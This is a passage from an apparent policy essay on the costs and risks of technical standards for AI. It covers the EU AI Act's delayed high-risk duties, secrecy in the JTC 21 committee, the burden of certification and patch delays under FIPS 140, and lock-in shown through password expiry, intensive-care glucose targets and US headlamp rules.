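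The 16-month postponement reduces safety partly because of how the Act treats existing systems. Apart from a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities, the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they began, unless the company later makes a significant change to its design. Under the old date, the maker of hiring software that goes on sale in January 2027 would have had to meet the duties from the first day, but it can now sell that software for the product's whole life without meeting them if the design does not change significantly.

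The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch early and to avoid large changes afterwards, including changes that would make the product safer. How much this matters depends on which changes authorities regard as significant. Companies update AI products often, so many systems could lose the exemption within a year or two. But if authorities interpret "significant" narrowly, a company could keep improving its product in small steps and never have to meet the duties.

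The case for waiting is that, without standards, companies would have had to guess what the duties meant. Similarly, under the EU's law on radio equipment, Smith writes, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products before a harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties became available in 2025. Such costs might drive a small AI company out of the market, though a large one could afford them. Authorities would also have found it hard to compare companies that each chose their own measure of accuracy.

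This argument is stronger for some duties than for others. Without an agreed method of measurement, a company can still keep logs and name a person to oversee a system, if imperfectly, but it has much less idea of what "appropriate" accuracy requires. The EU could perhaps have started the simpler duties in 2026 and postponed the rest. That would have protected people sooner, but companies would have had to set up their procedures before knowing the technical requirements behind them.

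The Commission also had the power to write common specifications. In February 2026 it said that it was concerned about the delay but had no plans to use this power, because it valued standards that reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider using the power if the finished standards proved inadequate.

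If the Commission had firmly planned to write common specifications itself, it would have pressed the committee to agree, much as the neutral party does in Farrell and Simcoe's model. It kept that option in reserve instead, which left more room for consensus but gave up much of this pressure. Its officials might also have written worse rules than the committee, since they faced the same lack of established tests.

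### Who can see how the committee works

Most of JTC 21's work happens in private. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the minutes of one JTC 21 working group and the affiliations of its experts. The Commission replied that it did not hold them. On the committee's internal platform, even officials can see only which national body appointed an expert, not the expert's employer. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

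The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to make experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents public, have consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests on the committee. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so she directed her questions to the Commission.

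Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice gave the complaint some support. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to finished harmonised standards. It did not decide whether the public may also see the agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

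The Commission argues that the public may not see draft standards and minutes, or at least that these judgments give it no right to. A standard has legal effect only once it is in the Official Journal, so the Commission does not regard drafts and minutes as law. It says that publishing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. It adds that any stakeholder can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

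That last reassurance is weak for standards that go through the October 2025 shortcut. If a draft passes the enquiry and skips the final vote, the committee saves the public's comments for the next version. By the time people outside the committee first saw the text, it would be too late to change the edition that companies will have to use.

The two sides also disagree about who dominates the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory says large technology companies have too much influence. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Those figures are hard to check without a list of affiliations, and "independent" could include a consultant whose clients are technology companies. A headcount is also weak evidence of who has the time to write the drafts.

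To make standard-setting more balanced, the EU funds four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. Their grants total about €4.2 million a year on average, for all their standards work and not only AI. A representative of small firms leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that these organisations struggle with the cost of such long procedures.

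In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but that access to agendas, minutes and participants was still unresolved. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman), asked for a meeting on whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's requests are not legally binding, so the Commission decides whether to follow them.

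Publishing the committee's minutes could slow its work if experts became less willing to compromise in public. But it would also help outsiders assess the arguments that delay the standards. For example, readers would judge an objection to an accuracy test differently if they knew that the expert who raised it worked for a company whose product would fail.

### Which causes would slow other standards

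Some of JTC 21's difficulties came from the way the EU made this law. The Commission requested the standards before the text was final, and legislators gave the whole set a deadline that left less time than a single international standard often needs. The committee also had to turn fundamental rights into requirements that engineers can test, which most product standards do not involve. A voluntary standard for dangerous-capability tests would avoid most of these problems. Its drafters could start with the tests that companies already run, and a delay would not force legislators to postpone a law.

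The lack of settled methods would remain, because it comes from the technology, and a large group of experts with conflicting interests would still need time to agree. Consensus can be slow even on a well-understood subject. According to Smith, the European cement standard has been under revision for more than a decade.

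## What it costs to follow a standard and prove it

A company that adopts a standard has to change any practices that fall short, document what it does, pay an auditor to check, and keep the certificate valid as its products change. Suppose a standard requires developers to test every new model for dangerous biological capabilities. A developer that has never done this has to hire biologists, run the tests and perhaps delay a release. It also has to record how it chose the tests and who approved the results, so that an auditor can follow the decision months later. The auditor charges for reading these records and interviewing staff. When the developer updates the model, it has to decide whether the old results still apply.

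Only the testing directly shows the developer whether its model is dangerous, and the rest of the money pays for proof that it followed the standard. A developer that already tests its models well therefore gains little safety from the standard but still pays for the documents and the audit. These can still be worth paying for, since writing a procedure down can expose gaps in it, and outsiders have little reason to take a company's word for its own safety.

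### Why small developers pay proportionally more

Some of these costs hardly depend on the size of the company. A developer with 20 employees has to read the same standard and write many of the same procedures as one with 2,000. In the invented example below, certification costs every company $100,000 plus $500 per employee.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 20 | 2,000 |
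| Annual spending | $4 million | $400 million |
| Fixed cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost that grows with staff | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Total | $110,000 | $1.1 million |
| Share of annual spending | 2.75% | 0.275% |

The large developer pays ten times as much but has a hundred times the budget, so it spends a smaller share of its budget. Almost all of that difference comes from the fixed cost. Real fees can also be the same for companies of any size. NIST, which reviews encryption products for the US government, charges $16,000 to $19,000 for a full review in 2026, depending on the security level, and lists no discount for small companies.

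The price of an audit hardly matters to a frontier developer, which loses more when the audit delays a release or takes up its specialists' time. The fixed cost is a bigger problem for newcomers and for small companies that build products on other companies' models.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, is the main AI standard that companies can already get certified against. It lists 38 controls (specific safeguards and procedures) under nine objectives, according to Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost Breakdown*. The controls cover areas such as governance, risk management and oversight of AI systems in use.

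NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, which also sells audits, describes a two-stage check. In the first stage, auditors read the company's documents to check which activities the certificate will cover, whether management is committed, and how the company has designed its controls, and they point out any gaps. In the second stage, they check whether the company has put the system into practice and whether it works. The length of the audit depends first on how many people work on AI, and then on features of the organisation and its systems.

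Neither stage tests a model's behaviour. An auditor might confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing risks and follows it, but would not try to get instructions for a weapon out of the model. Certification by itself therefore doesn't show whether an organisation is safer in practice.

Roberts and Ziosi note that there are no public datasets on who adopts which standard, so it is hard to say how many AI developers hold the certificate. They name Anthropic and the IT services company Infosys among the early users.

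Published prices come mostly from companies that sell help with certification, so they are weak evidence. ISMS.online's *Certification Cost* gives £5,000 to £15,000 a year for compliance software, which the company sells, and £4,000 to £22,500 for consultants, not including the annual follow-up audits. CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost* describes an Australian healthcare company that already held two other ISO certificates and paid $35,000, and estimates that a similar company without them would have paid $70,000 to $90,000 (currency not specified). Neither source covers a frontier developer, whose audit would presumably take longer because more of its staff work on AI.

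### What the EU AI Act might cost

Cost estimates for the EU AI Act differ mainly in what they assume companies already do. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected the requirements to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and checking compliance to cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these are 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission also expected companies using the system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

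These figures exclude the cost of setting up a quality management system, which EN 18286 covers. The study behind the Commission's estimate put that cost at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company starting from nothing, plus about €71,000 a year for upkeep. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in 2021 that a small company could therefore have to pay up to €400,000, and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

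Researchers from the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the original study, objected to both numbers. Many companies already had a quality management system and would only need to extend it. The €31 billion figure was also calculated by applying a cost meant for high-risk systems to AI spending in general, although the study expected only a small share of systems to be high-risk.

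The criticism of the larger estimate seems right, but the Commission's figures are uncertain too. All these calculations predate the final legal text and JTC 21's standards, so nobody could yet know what an accuracy test would cost.

### How certification can delay a security patch

The cost of keeping a certificate valid is easiest to see in encryption. A cryptographic module is the software or hardware that encrypts data in a product such as a phone or a router. The United States and Canada jointly run a programme that validates modules against a standard called FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and government staff review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. US agencies that need encryption must use a validated module. *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53* (Vaughan, 2024) quotes NIST as viewing unvalidated cryptography as "providing no protection".

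Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) report in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that testing and validation have taken up to two years, while new versions of the software appear every few weeks or months. They attribute the delays to too few staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documents. In *What Happens on September 21 2026*, SafeLogic, which sells encryption modules, cites programme data showing that the average time for the government's part alone rose from 367 days under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to 542 under the current one, FIPS 140-3.

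Much of that time can pass before anyone reviews the module. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module, part of a project that tracks security certificates, shows 377 days in the government's process. The module spent 329 of those days waiting for review, 25 in review and 23 in settling the reviewers' comments. An Intel module spent 250 of its 341 days waiting, according to sec-certs. These two modules are not a representative sample.

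A long wait is more dangerous when someone finds a flaw in a certified module. The certificate covers only the exact version that the laboratory tested. If the vendor repairs the flaw, the repaired version is not validated, even though the old one still is, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016). An agency then has to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired module that counts as no protection under NIST's general rule.

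NIST advises agencies to install the patch quickly and validate it afterwards. It offers a faster procedure, which costs $2,500, for patches that fix published vulnerabilities. But it leaves the decision to each agency, and an official who follows the advice may still have to explain to an auditor why the system uses an unvalidated module.

Flaws often come to light after certification. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of Common Criteria, another international scheme for certifying security products, found known vulnerabilities in the products behind 88 of 1,631 active certificates, or about 5%. Researchers or vendors disclosed 59% of the vulnerabilities in certified products after the certification date. Most certified products have no known vulnerabilities, but the people running a scheme with thousands of products have to expect new ones regularly.

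### What officials did about the delays

FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, changed its rules to deal with the conflict between using validated software and installing the latest patches. Its January 2025 policy (FedRAMP, 2025) distinguishes between a validated module stream, in which a provider installs only certified versions, and an update stream, in which it installs the latest patches, validated or not. FedRAMP generally prefers the update stream, because a known vulnerability can create more risk than the missing validation. Providers that use an update stream must show that vendors submit major new versions for validation within six months of release.

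FedRAMP generally favours installing a patch over keeping the certified version, even when the patch changes the tested functions, but it allows exceptions. A provider might reasonably keep the certified version if it has already blocked the known attack in another way, since the new version could contain mistakes that validation would have found. The preference for patching is easier to defend when the patch doesn't change the encryption itself, as is the case with many patches.

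The old rules seem to have affected vendors. After the new policy, Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes widely used encryption software, announced that it would offer patches to users of its certified modules as soon as they were ready. It called these patches "now permissible", provided the cryptographic functions stayed the same, which is a narrower reading of the policy than FedRAMP's own. This is good evidence that certification discouraged some repairs, but it doesn't show how many systems stayed vulnerable or for how long.

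FedRAMP's 2026 rules keep the same approach, but the requirement depends on the class of certificate. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) requires Class D providers to use validated modules or their update streams, recommends this for Class C, and makes it optional for Classes A and B.

The validation programme also tried to shorten its queue. In 2024 it began issuing interim certificates to modules that had joined the queue before that year. These certificates last two years instead of five, according to *FIPS 140 Validation*, a document from HCAI, a California state agency. The programme reviewed the modules less rigorously, so the certificates offer "reduced assurance", according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* by atsec, a testing laboratory. The laboratory thought the interim certificates had much improved the queue. Lawlor (2025), in slides from another laboratory,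 said the measures had not significantly shortened the process, and counted 236 modules still in it in September 2025.

The queue has since shrunk. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 23 November 2026 lists 183 modules, only 12 of which were waiting for review. Eight of those had waited less than four weeks. The other four had waited about a year or more, but a laboratory has to pay NIST's fee before a review can start, so the government may not have caused those delays. Review can still be slow. One module, for example, had been under review since 30 July.

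It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from working more efficiently. Lawlor reported that the programme planned narrower reviews for some simpler modules, which would shorten the queue partly by checking less. NIST is also automating the process during 2026. Laboratories will submit evidence in a standard format, and software will immediately flag anything missing. Celi and colleagues expect human reviewers to remain necessary. Their project began with new modules and left submissions that only fix a vulnerability for a later phase.

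A certificate for a particular AI model would create a similar conflict. If users found a way to make a certified model give instructions for a weapon, the developer would want to retrain it immediately, but the retrained model would no longer be the one the auditor had tested. FedRAMP's solution might not work well for models, because retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it responds to others, whereas a programmer can often repair part of a program without touching its encryption. Releasing the repair before retesting would therefore be riskier for a model than for many encryption patches, though it might still be the better choice.

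The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed worried that a certificate for a language model could lose its value soon after it was issued, and some thought organisational certificates might be better for that reason. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers the organisation, can stay valid after a model update because it contains so little information about the model. A more informative certificate would need renewing more often, and each renewal would cost money and take specialists' time.

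### Does compliance take people away from safety work?

Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a developer asks these specialists to prepare evidence for auditors, they have less time to look for new dangers. The developer could hire other people to write the documents, but the specialists would still have to explain the tests and check the documents.

The encryption programme provides some evidence for this concern. NIST says there are now too many modules, and they are too complex, for the staff available at vendors, laboratories and the validation programme. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people worked across the whole programme. Certification can use up a limited supply of specialists. But neither NIST nor Lawlor measured what the vendors' staff would otherwise have done, so this evidence doesn't show that security work suffered.

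Supporters usually reply that a common standard reduces paperwork. Without one, a developer may have to answer a separate security questionnaire from each large customer and prepare different evidence for each government. If each questionnaire took 20 hours and a certificate replaced 50 of them a year, the developer would save 1,000 hours. A certificate that took 600 hours a year to maintain would then be worthwhile even if it did nothing for safety. If it replaced only 20 questionnaires, it would save 400 hours, less than the time needed to maintain it.

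FIPS 140 supports part of this reply, because US agencies, many private companies and some foreign governments accept the same validation. The evidence for AI is weaker. CertBetter's example suggests that a company can reuse much of its work from one ISO certificate for the next, but this is a single anecdote from a seller. The people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping standards and similar documents, which confirms the problem but doesn't show that another standard would solve it.

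A new standard adds to the paperwork unless customers and governments accept it in place of something else. The EU did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, so a company with that certificate still needs EN 18286, or another way of showing compliance, to sell high-risk systems in Europe. It can reuse some documents but has to maintain two sets of evidence. The evidence that compliance takes up scarce specialists' time is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for the promised savings, although nobody seems to have measured either at a frontier AI developer.

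## How a standard can keep an immature practice in use

If a committee standardises an immature practice, meaning one that nobody has tested well or that something better will probably replace soon, companies may have to keep following it after they know it is wrong. This harm is harder to see than audit fees or delayed patches, which show up in someone's budget or queue. Economists call it lock-in when people keep using a practice, despite knowing a better one, because switching is costly or forbidden.

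### How lock-in builds up

Suppose a committee has to choose a test for whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. It picks the best one available at the time, a fixed set of 500 questions. A law then cites the standard, large customers write it into their contracts, and auditors add it to their checklists. Developers build software around the questions and train staff to use it. They also collect several years of scores, which they can compare with a new model's scores only if the new model is given the same test.

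Two years later, a researcher shows that the official test's questions miss the skills an attacker would need most. A developer that switched to a better test would lose its certificate. If its model later caused harm, it would also have to explain in court why it had abandoned the official test, whereas a developer that kept the old one could say it had done what the experts recommended. A company may therefore protect itself best by keeping a test it no longer trusts. It could run both tests, but it would have to pay for both.

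Lock-in may also delay or prevent the research that would persuade the committee to change the standard. When every developer uses the same test, researchers have less reason to invent another, because few companies could use it. They also can't measure the official test's effect by comparing companies that use it with companies that don't.

When a standard keeps an immature practice in use, the harm depends on how long it takes to put a corrected standard in place after people learn that the current one is wrong. A revision that went through the same ISO stages as a new standard could take three years, while developers have replaced some AI safety practices within a year or two.

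### Why companies may wait for each other

Companies can get stuck with an inferior standard even when no law stops them from switching. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether the benefits of a common standard could trap a whole industry this way, which they called excess inertia. The table below gives an invented example in which companies A and B use the same old technology and could move to a better one. Each cell shows A's yearly gain followed by B's, in millions of dollars.

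| | B keeps the old technology | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old technology | 5, 5 | 5, 2 |
| A switches | 2, 5 | 8, 8 |

Both companies would gain 3 million a year if they switched together. But a company that switched alone would lose 3 million, because its products would no longer work with the other's.

If each company knows these numbers, both can switch. Once A switches, B gets 5 million for staying and 8 million for following, so it follows. A can predict this, so it has no reason to wait. Farrell and Saloner likewise found that an industry does not get trapped in an inferior standard when its firms have complete information and identical preferences.

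A may not know whether B wants to switch, since B may have just built a factory for the old technology. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B would follow, switching is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 million to A on average, less than the 5 million it gets by staying, so A waits. If B has the same doubts about A, it waits too, and both lose 3 million a year although both would like to switch. With these numbers, A needs to believe that B is more likely than not to follow. A credible promise from B to switch would solve the problem.

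Companies rarely all switch on the same day. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that when a transition has to be gradual, the first companies to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. This is another reason to let others go first. But an industry can also switch too quickly, which Farrell and Saloner called excess momentum, because switching strands the people who still use the old technology and those who switch don't bear that harm.

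### Where safety practices differ

The model fits safety practices only in part. A railway with its own gauge loses traffic, but a developer with a better test for biological risk learns more about its AI model whether or not its rivals use the test. If it is the only one using the test, customers and regulators can no longer compare its results with other developers', but that loss is usually smaller than the one in the table.

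Most of the penalty for leaving a safety standard comes from the people who enforce it. This makes leaving harder in one way, because two companies that agreed to switch together would both still lose their certificates. It makes leaving easier in another way, because if the committee changes the standard, each company can switch without guessing what the other will do. Companies therefore mainly need a quick revision or permission to deviate, whereas to leave a compatibility standard they would need to coordinate with each other.

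The table also assumes that the companies gain from the better technology. If most of the gain goes to other people, a company would have little reason to ask for an outdated test to be revised, especially one that its models pass easily.

A company can follow a standard and still adopt a new practice if it can add the new practice to the old one. A developer, for example, can run two tests on the same model. But a company can't both make employees change their passwords regularly and let them keep the same ones, and a doctor can't aim for two different blood-sugar levels in the same patient. In such cases, following the standard means giving up the improvement altogether.

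Economists disagree about how often lock-in happens. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived although better layouts existed. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) notes that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the evidence for this and argue that markets typically settle on the best available technology as long as the benefits of changing exceed the costs. It adds that natural experiments that could resolve the debate are hard to find. Safety offers some better cases, because researchers have sometimes measured whether the old practice worked, and the date a rule changed gives a rough way to separate the rule's effect from that of habit.

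### Forced password changes

For decades, many employers made their staff change their passwords every few months. The idea was older than the standards that required it. Reinhold (2020), in *Possible reason why password usage rules are such a mess*, quotes Peter Gutmann's suggestion that it came from the Ware Report, an early study of computer security for the US military. The report discussed passwords as if they were countersigns, the secret words soldiers use to identify themselves to a sentry.

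Regular password changes became a federal standard in 1985, when the National Bureau of Standards' *Password Usage* required every federal agency that used passwords to set a maximum lifetime for them. The limit was one year, with a change every three months recommended where practical, according to *What is a FIPS112-compliant password?* by IdenTrust, a company that sells digital certificates. A similar Defense Department guideline, reproduced in the department's *The Rainbow Books*, stated that a user's password "must be changed periodically".

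The federal standard made it much easier to be too strict than too lenient. An agency's security officer could exceed its requirements on the basis of a risk analysis. To do less, the head of the agency had to apply to the Secretary of Commerce for a waiver, show "appreciable performance or cost advantages", allow 45 days for an answer, and change nothing until the waiver arrived. So an official who thought that frequent changes weakened security could not simply stop them to test the idea. Better security was not among the grounds for a waiver, presumably because the writers assumed that fewer restrictions would always weaken it.

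Users were originally made to change their passwords because an attacker might guess them. In *Lynn R Grant*, an online post, Barry Shein (1988) quotes a colleague's account of how the Defense Department decided how long a password could be kept. The department counted the possible passwords, estimated how long an attacker would need to try them all, and made users change theirs after a small fraction of that time. Shein then did the calculation for passwords of eight characters, each chosen from 100, and an attacker making 10,000 guesses a second. Trying every password would take about 32,000 years, so a user could keep one for 32 years and the attacker would have tried only a thousandth of the possibilities.

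People choose much weaker passwords than this calculation assumes. But a rule that makes users change their passwords after three months won't stop an attacker who guesses "password1" on the first day.

In 2003 NIST, formerly the National Bureau of Standards, returned to the subject with a guideline by a manager named Bill Burr. *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) reports that the guideline recommended a mixture of characters and a change every 90 days. Many companies based their password rules on it. Burr had looked for data to base his advice on but found none, and he was under pressure to finish, according to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*. In 2017 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of what he had done.

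The guideline was more flexible than this history suggests. It included a way to estimate a password's strength, which agencies could use to keep the risk of a password being guessed within a set limit. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) explains that under a federal programme for online services, an attacker's chance of guessing a password over its lifetime could be no more than one in 1,024, or one in 16,384 for more sensitive services. This was a performance standard, and changing passwords often was only one way to meet it.

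Requiring password changes every 90 days was also a poor way to limit the risk of guessing. Suppose a system allows ten wrong guesses a day and has to meet the stricter limit, a 1 in 16,384 chance that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime. With a 90-day lifetime, an attacker gets 900 guesses, so there must be at least 15 million or so equally likely passwords. With a one-year lifetime, the attacker gets 3,650 guesses, so there must be about 60 million. An agency could therefore have extended the lifetime to a year by adding one random digit to each password, which gives ten times as many possibilities when about four times as many would be enough. The 90-day limit may have spread because it is easy to write into a policy and easy for an auditor to check.

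In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested whether password expiry worked, using old accounts at the University of North Carolina, which made its staff and students choose a new password every three months. Expiry is mainly meant to lock out an attacker who has already learned a password, so they measured how often someone who knew an old password could work out a later one.

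The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts and recovered about 31,000 of them. They then wrote a program that took an old password and applied the small changes people tend to make, such as replacing "tar!heel1" with "tar!heel2". The program learned from some accounts which changes were most common, and tried those first on the others.

An attacker with a copy of the scrambled password can make as many guesses as their computer allows. That way, the program found the later password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker who has to type guesses into a login page gets only a few attempts, but the program still broke 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten. When it could guess freely, the program broke 40% of accounts even among the fifth with the strongest passwords.

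These figures probably make expiry look somewhat worse than it was. Zhang and colleagues could use only the 7,752 accounts for which they had recovered a suitable old password, and the owners of the others may have been more careful. Even if the program had failed on every excluded account, it would still have broken about 31% of the total. The new password kept the attacker out in most cases. Whether expiry was worth the trouble depends on how often attackers steal passwords unnoticed, and on whether people choose worse passwords when they know they must soon replace them.

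Zhang and colleagues could not answer that last question because they had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry. They also knew of no earlier measurement of whether expiry worked, although it had been a normal part of computer security for over 25 years. When almost everyone follows a practice, researchers have few places to see what happens without it.

As early as 2009, a NIST draft guide to managing passwords said that changing them periodically only "slightly reduces" the risk of an attacker cracking them. But NIST did not reverse its advice until 2017, and according to the blog Bentham's Gaze, the new text largely followed guidance that a British government agency had published in 2015. The 2017 rule, in *NIST SP 800-63B, Section 5.1.1.2 Memorized Secret Verifiers*, said that systems "SHOULD NOT" make people change passwords without a reason, but must force a change if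 there is evidence that someone has stolen one. The questions and answers on *NIST Special Publication 800-63* give much the same reason as the 2010 study: attackers can make the same common changes to an old password that users do, so expiry creates a false sense of security.

"SHOULD NOT" is advice, so an agency could keep its 90-day rule and still comply. The 2025 revision, NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, turned the advice into a prohibition, so government systems now "SHALL NOT" require users to change their passwords periodically. That gets rid of the old rule faster, but it stops agencies from testing whether expiry is useful in some unusual setting.

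Other documents took longer to change. NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems still required agencies to enforce a maximum password lifetime, as CSF Tools' *IA-5(1): Password-Based Authentication* shows, until a new edition dropped the requirement in 2020. Agencies could choose the lifetime, but for three years two NIST publications gave contradictory advice on whether to have one. The 2022 edition of the payment card industry's security standard, which shops must follow to accept cards, still required people who log in with only a password to change it every 90 days, unless the company continuously assesses the security of their accounts. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still thought it recommended expiry.

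The standards did not invent password expiry, and they can't fully explain why it lasted. NIST withdrew the 1985 standard in February 2005, yet five years later Zhang and colleagues still described expiry as almost universally accepted. Their own university was not a federal agency. Some security experts had also argued against expiry, as Cryptosmith's *Password Expiration Considered Harmful* does, and companies outside government were free to follow their advice. Most of these companies probably kept expiry because it was familiar and seemed cautious.

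Organisations under a binding standard were not free to drop the practice. A shop that agreed with the 2010 study still had to force changes if its card contract required them. The federal control bound agencies in the same way, at least formally. The standards may also have strengthened the habit elsewhere by giving it official approval, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### Tight blood-sugar control in intensive care

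Severe illness often raises a patient's blood sugar, even in people without diabetes. Doctors can lower it with insulin, but if they lower it too far, the brain runs short of fuel and the patient can have seizures or die. Until 2001, many intensive care units tolerated fairly high levels.

That year, Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues published a trial of 1,548 surgical patients on ventilators at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Doctors kept blood sugar at a normal 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre in half of the patients. The other half received insulin only if their blood sugar rose above 215. In the first group, 4.6% died in intensive care, compared with 8.0% in the second.

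The effect was large and the drug was cheap, but the evidence had weaknesses. The trial took place in one hospital, the staff knew which treatment each patient was receiving, and most patients had just had heart surgery. Patients also received more sugar through a drip than was usual elsewhere, which may have made insulin more helpful. The researchers stopped the trial early because the results looked good, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

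Professional bodies recommended blood-sugar limits before a larger trial had been done. In 2004, the American College of Endocrinology recommended an upper limit of 110 for intensive care. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes guidelines on severe infections, chose a more cautious 150. These guidelines were not standards in ISO's sense, and no law made doctors follow them. But the guidelines described good care, and many hospitals wrote blood-sugar targets into their instructions for nurses.

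In 2006, Van den Berghe's group tried the same treatment on 1,200 patients without surgery and found no significant difference in deaths overall. The larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, followed in March 2009. It randomly assigned about 6,100 patients in 42 hospitals to a target of 81 to 108 or to a looser one of 180 or less. After 90 days, 27.5% of the patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of the others. Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the patients under tight control and 0.5% of the others.

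NICE-SUGAR found that tight control was worse than moderate control, but not necessarily worse than the practice before 2001 that Leuven had tried to replace. Patients in its looser group received insulin when their blood sugar rose above 180 mg/dL, while those in Leuven's comparison group received it only above 215. The harm may also depend on how hospitals carry out the treatment. In a 2023 trial of over 9,000 patients, in which a computer program calculated the insulin doses, about as many patients died under tight control as under looser control.

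By June 2009, the main American associations of diabetes specialists and endocrinologists were recommending 140 to 180 for most patients in intensive care. They could change their guidelines in about three months because they had no formal enquiry to run and no legislation to amend.

Practice changed much less. Daniel Niven and colleagues examined records of about 350,000 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012 (*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units*, 2015). The share of patients with tightly controlled blood sugar rose slowly and steadily after the Leuven trial and hardly fell after NICE-SUGAR. The study used patients' blood-sugar levels, so it could not show what target each doctor was aiming for, and some patients have normal levels without insulin. But if most units had abandoned tight control, the share should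 have dropped clearly.

Since the national guidelines had already changed, they cannot be the direct reason that hospitals carried on. The hospitals' own written instructions may have been, because changing them means rewriting the form nurses use to decide how much insulin to give and retraining staff who have used it for years. Doctors may also have distrusted the new result, or believed that their own unit avoided dangerously low blood sugar. Habit and local rules seem to be the main reasons the practice persisted.

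The guidelines still did some harm earlier, by endorsing the treatment based on one hospital's results. It is hard to say how much, but the slow rise after 2001 suggests that the guidelines had a limited effect on practice, and some doctors would have adopted the treatment from reading the Leuven paper alone. Because the guidelines were voluntary, many hospitals still used looser targets, and the NICE-SUGAR researchers could enrol patients in both groups. If a law had required 110 everywhere, the researchers could not have given half their patients the treatment that turned out to be safer.

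### American headlamps

From the 1940 model year, practically all new American cars had sealed-beam headlamps, in which the bulb, reflector and lens form one closed unit of a fixed size. Older lamps dimmed with age because dirt and moisture got inside and dulled the reflector. Sealing the unit solved this problem. A driver who replaced a burnt-out lamp also got a new reflector and lens, and could buy the part at any garage.

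State rules, and from 1968 a federal safety standard, made sealed-beam headlamps compulsory. European manufacturers developed headlamps with replaceable bulbs, including brighter halogen ones, and could build these lamps in any shape. They sold cars with these lamps in Europe but had to fit sealed beams to the same models for the American market. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, did not allow replaceable bulbs until 1983, after a petition from Ford.

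It isn't clear that the old rule caused many deaths. Ford wanted the new replaceable-bulb lamps largely because they allowed a smoother front end, which reduces air resistance and saves fuel. The new lamps' plastic lenses can turn cloudy after some years, while a sealed beam gets a new glass lens with every replacement. The rule therefore blocked an alternative that was better in some ways and worse in others.

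Adaptive headlamps are a clearer case. With ordinary lamps, a driver must choose between a high beam, which dazzles oncoming drivers, and a low beam, which may not show a pedestrian in time. An adaptive lamp uses a camera to find other vehicles and dims only the part of the high beam that would hit them. In 2019 tests, the American Automobile Association found that a European adaptive system lit the road up to 86% better than an American low beam when another vehicle was approaching.

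The federal standard did not mention adaptive lamps when they appeared, because its writers had not imagined them. It required a low beam and a high beam, and set minimum and maximum brightness for each at particular points. A lamp that kept changing its pattern fitted neither description. These brightness limits were a kind of performance standard, but the writers had assumed that every car has exactly two beams.

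Toyota petitioned the regulator to change the rule in 2013. The regulator published a proposal in 2018, Congress ordered it in November 2021 to finish, and the final rule followed in February 2022. The revision took almost nine years from the petition, and longer counting from the first adaptive lamps on European roads.

The same companies were selling the lamps in Europe and asking for permission to sell them in the United States, so habit can't explain this gap. Without the rule, they would probably have offered the lamps to American buyers within a year or two, at least on expensive models.

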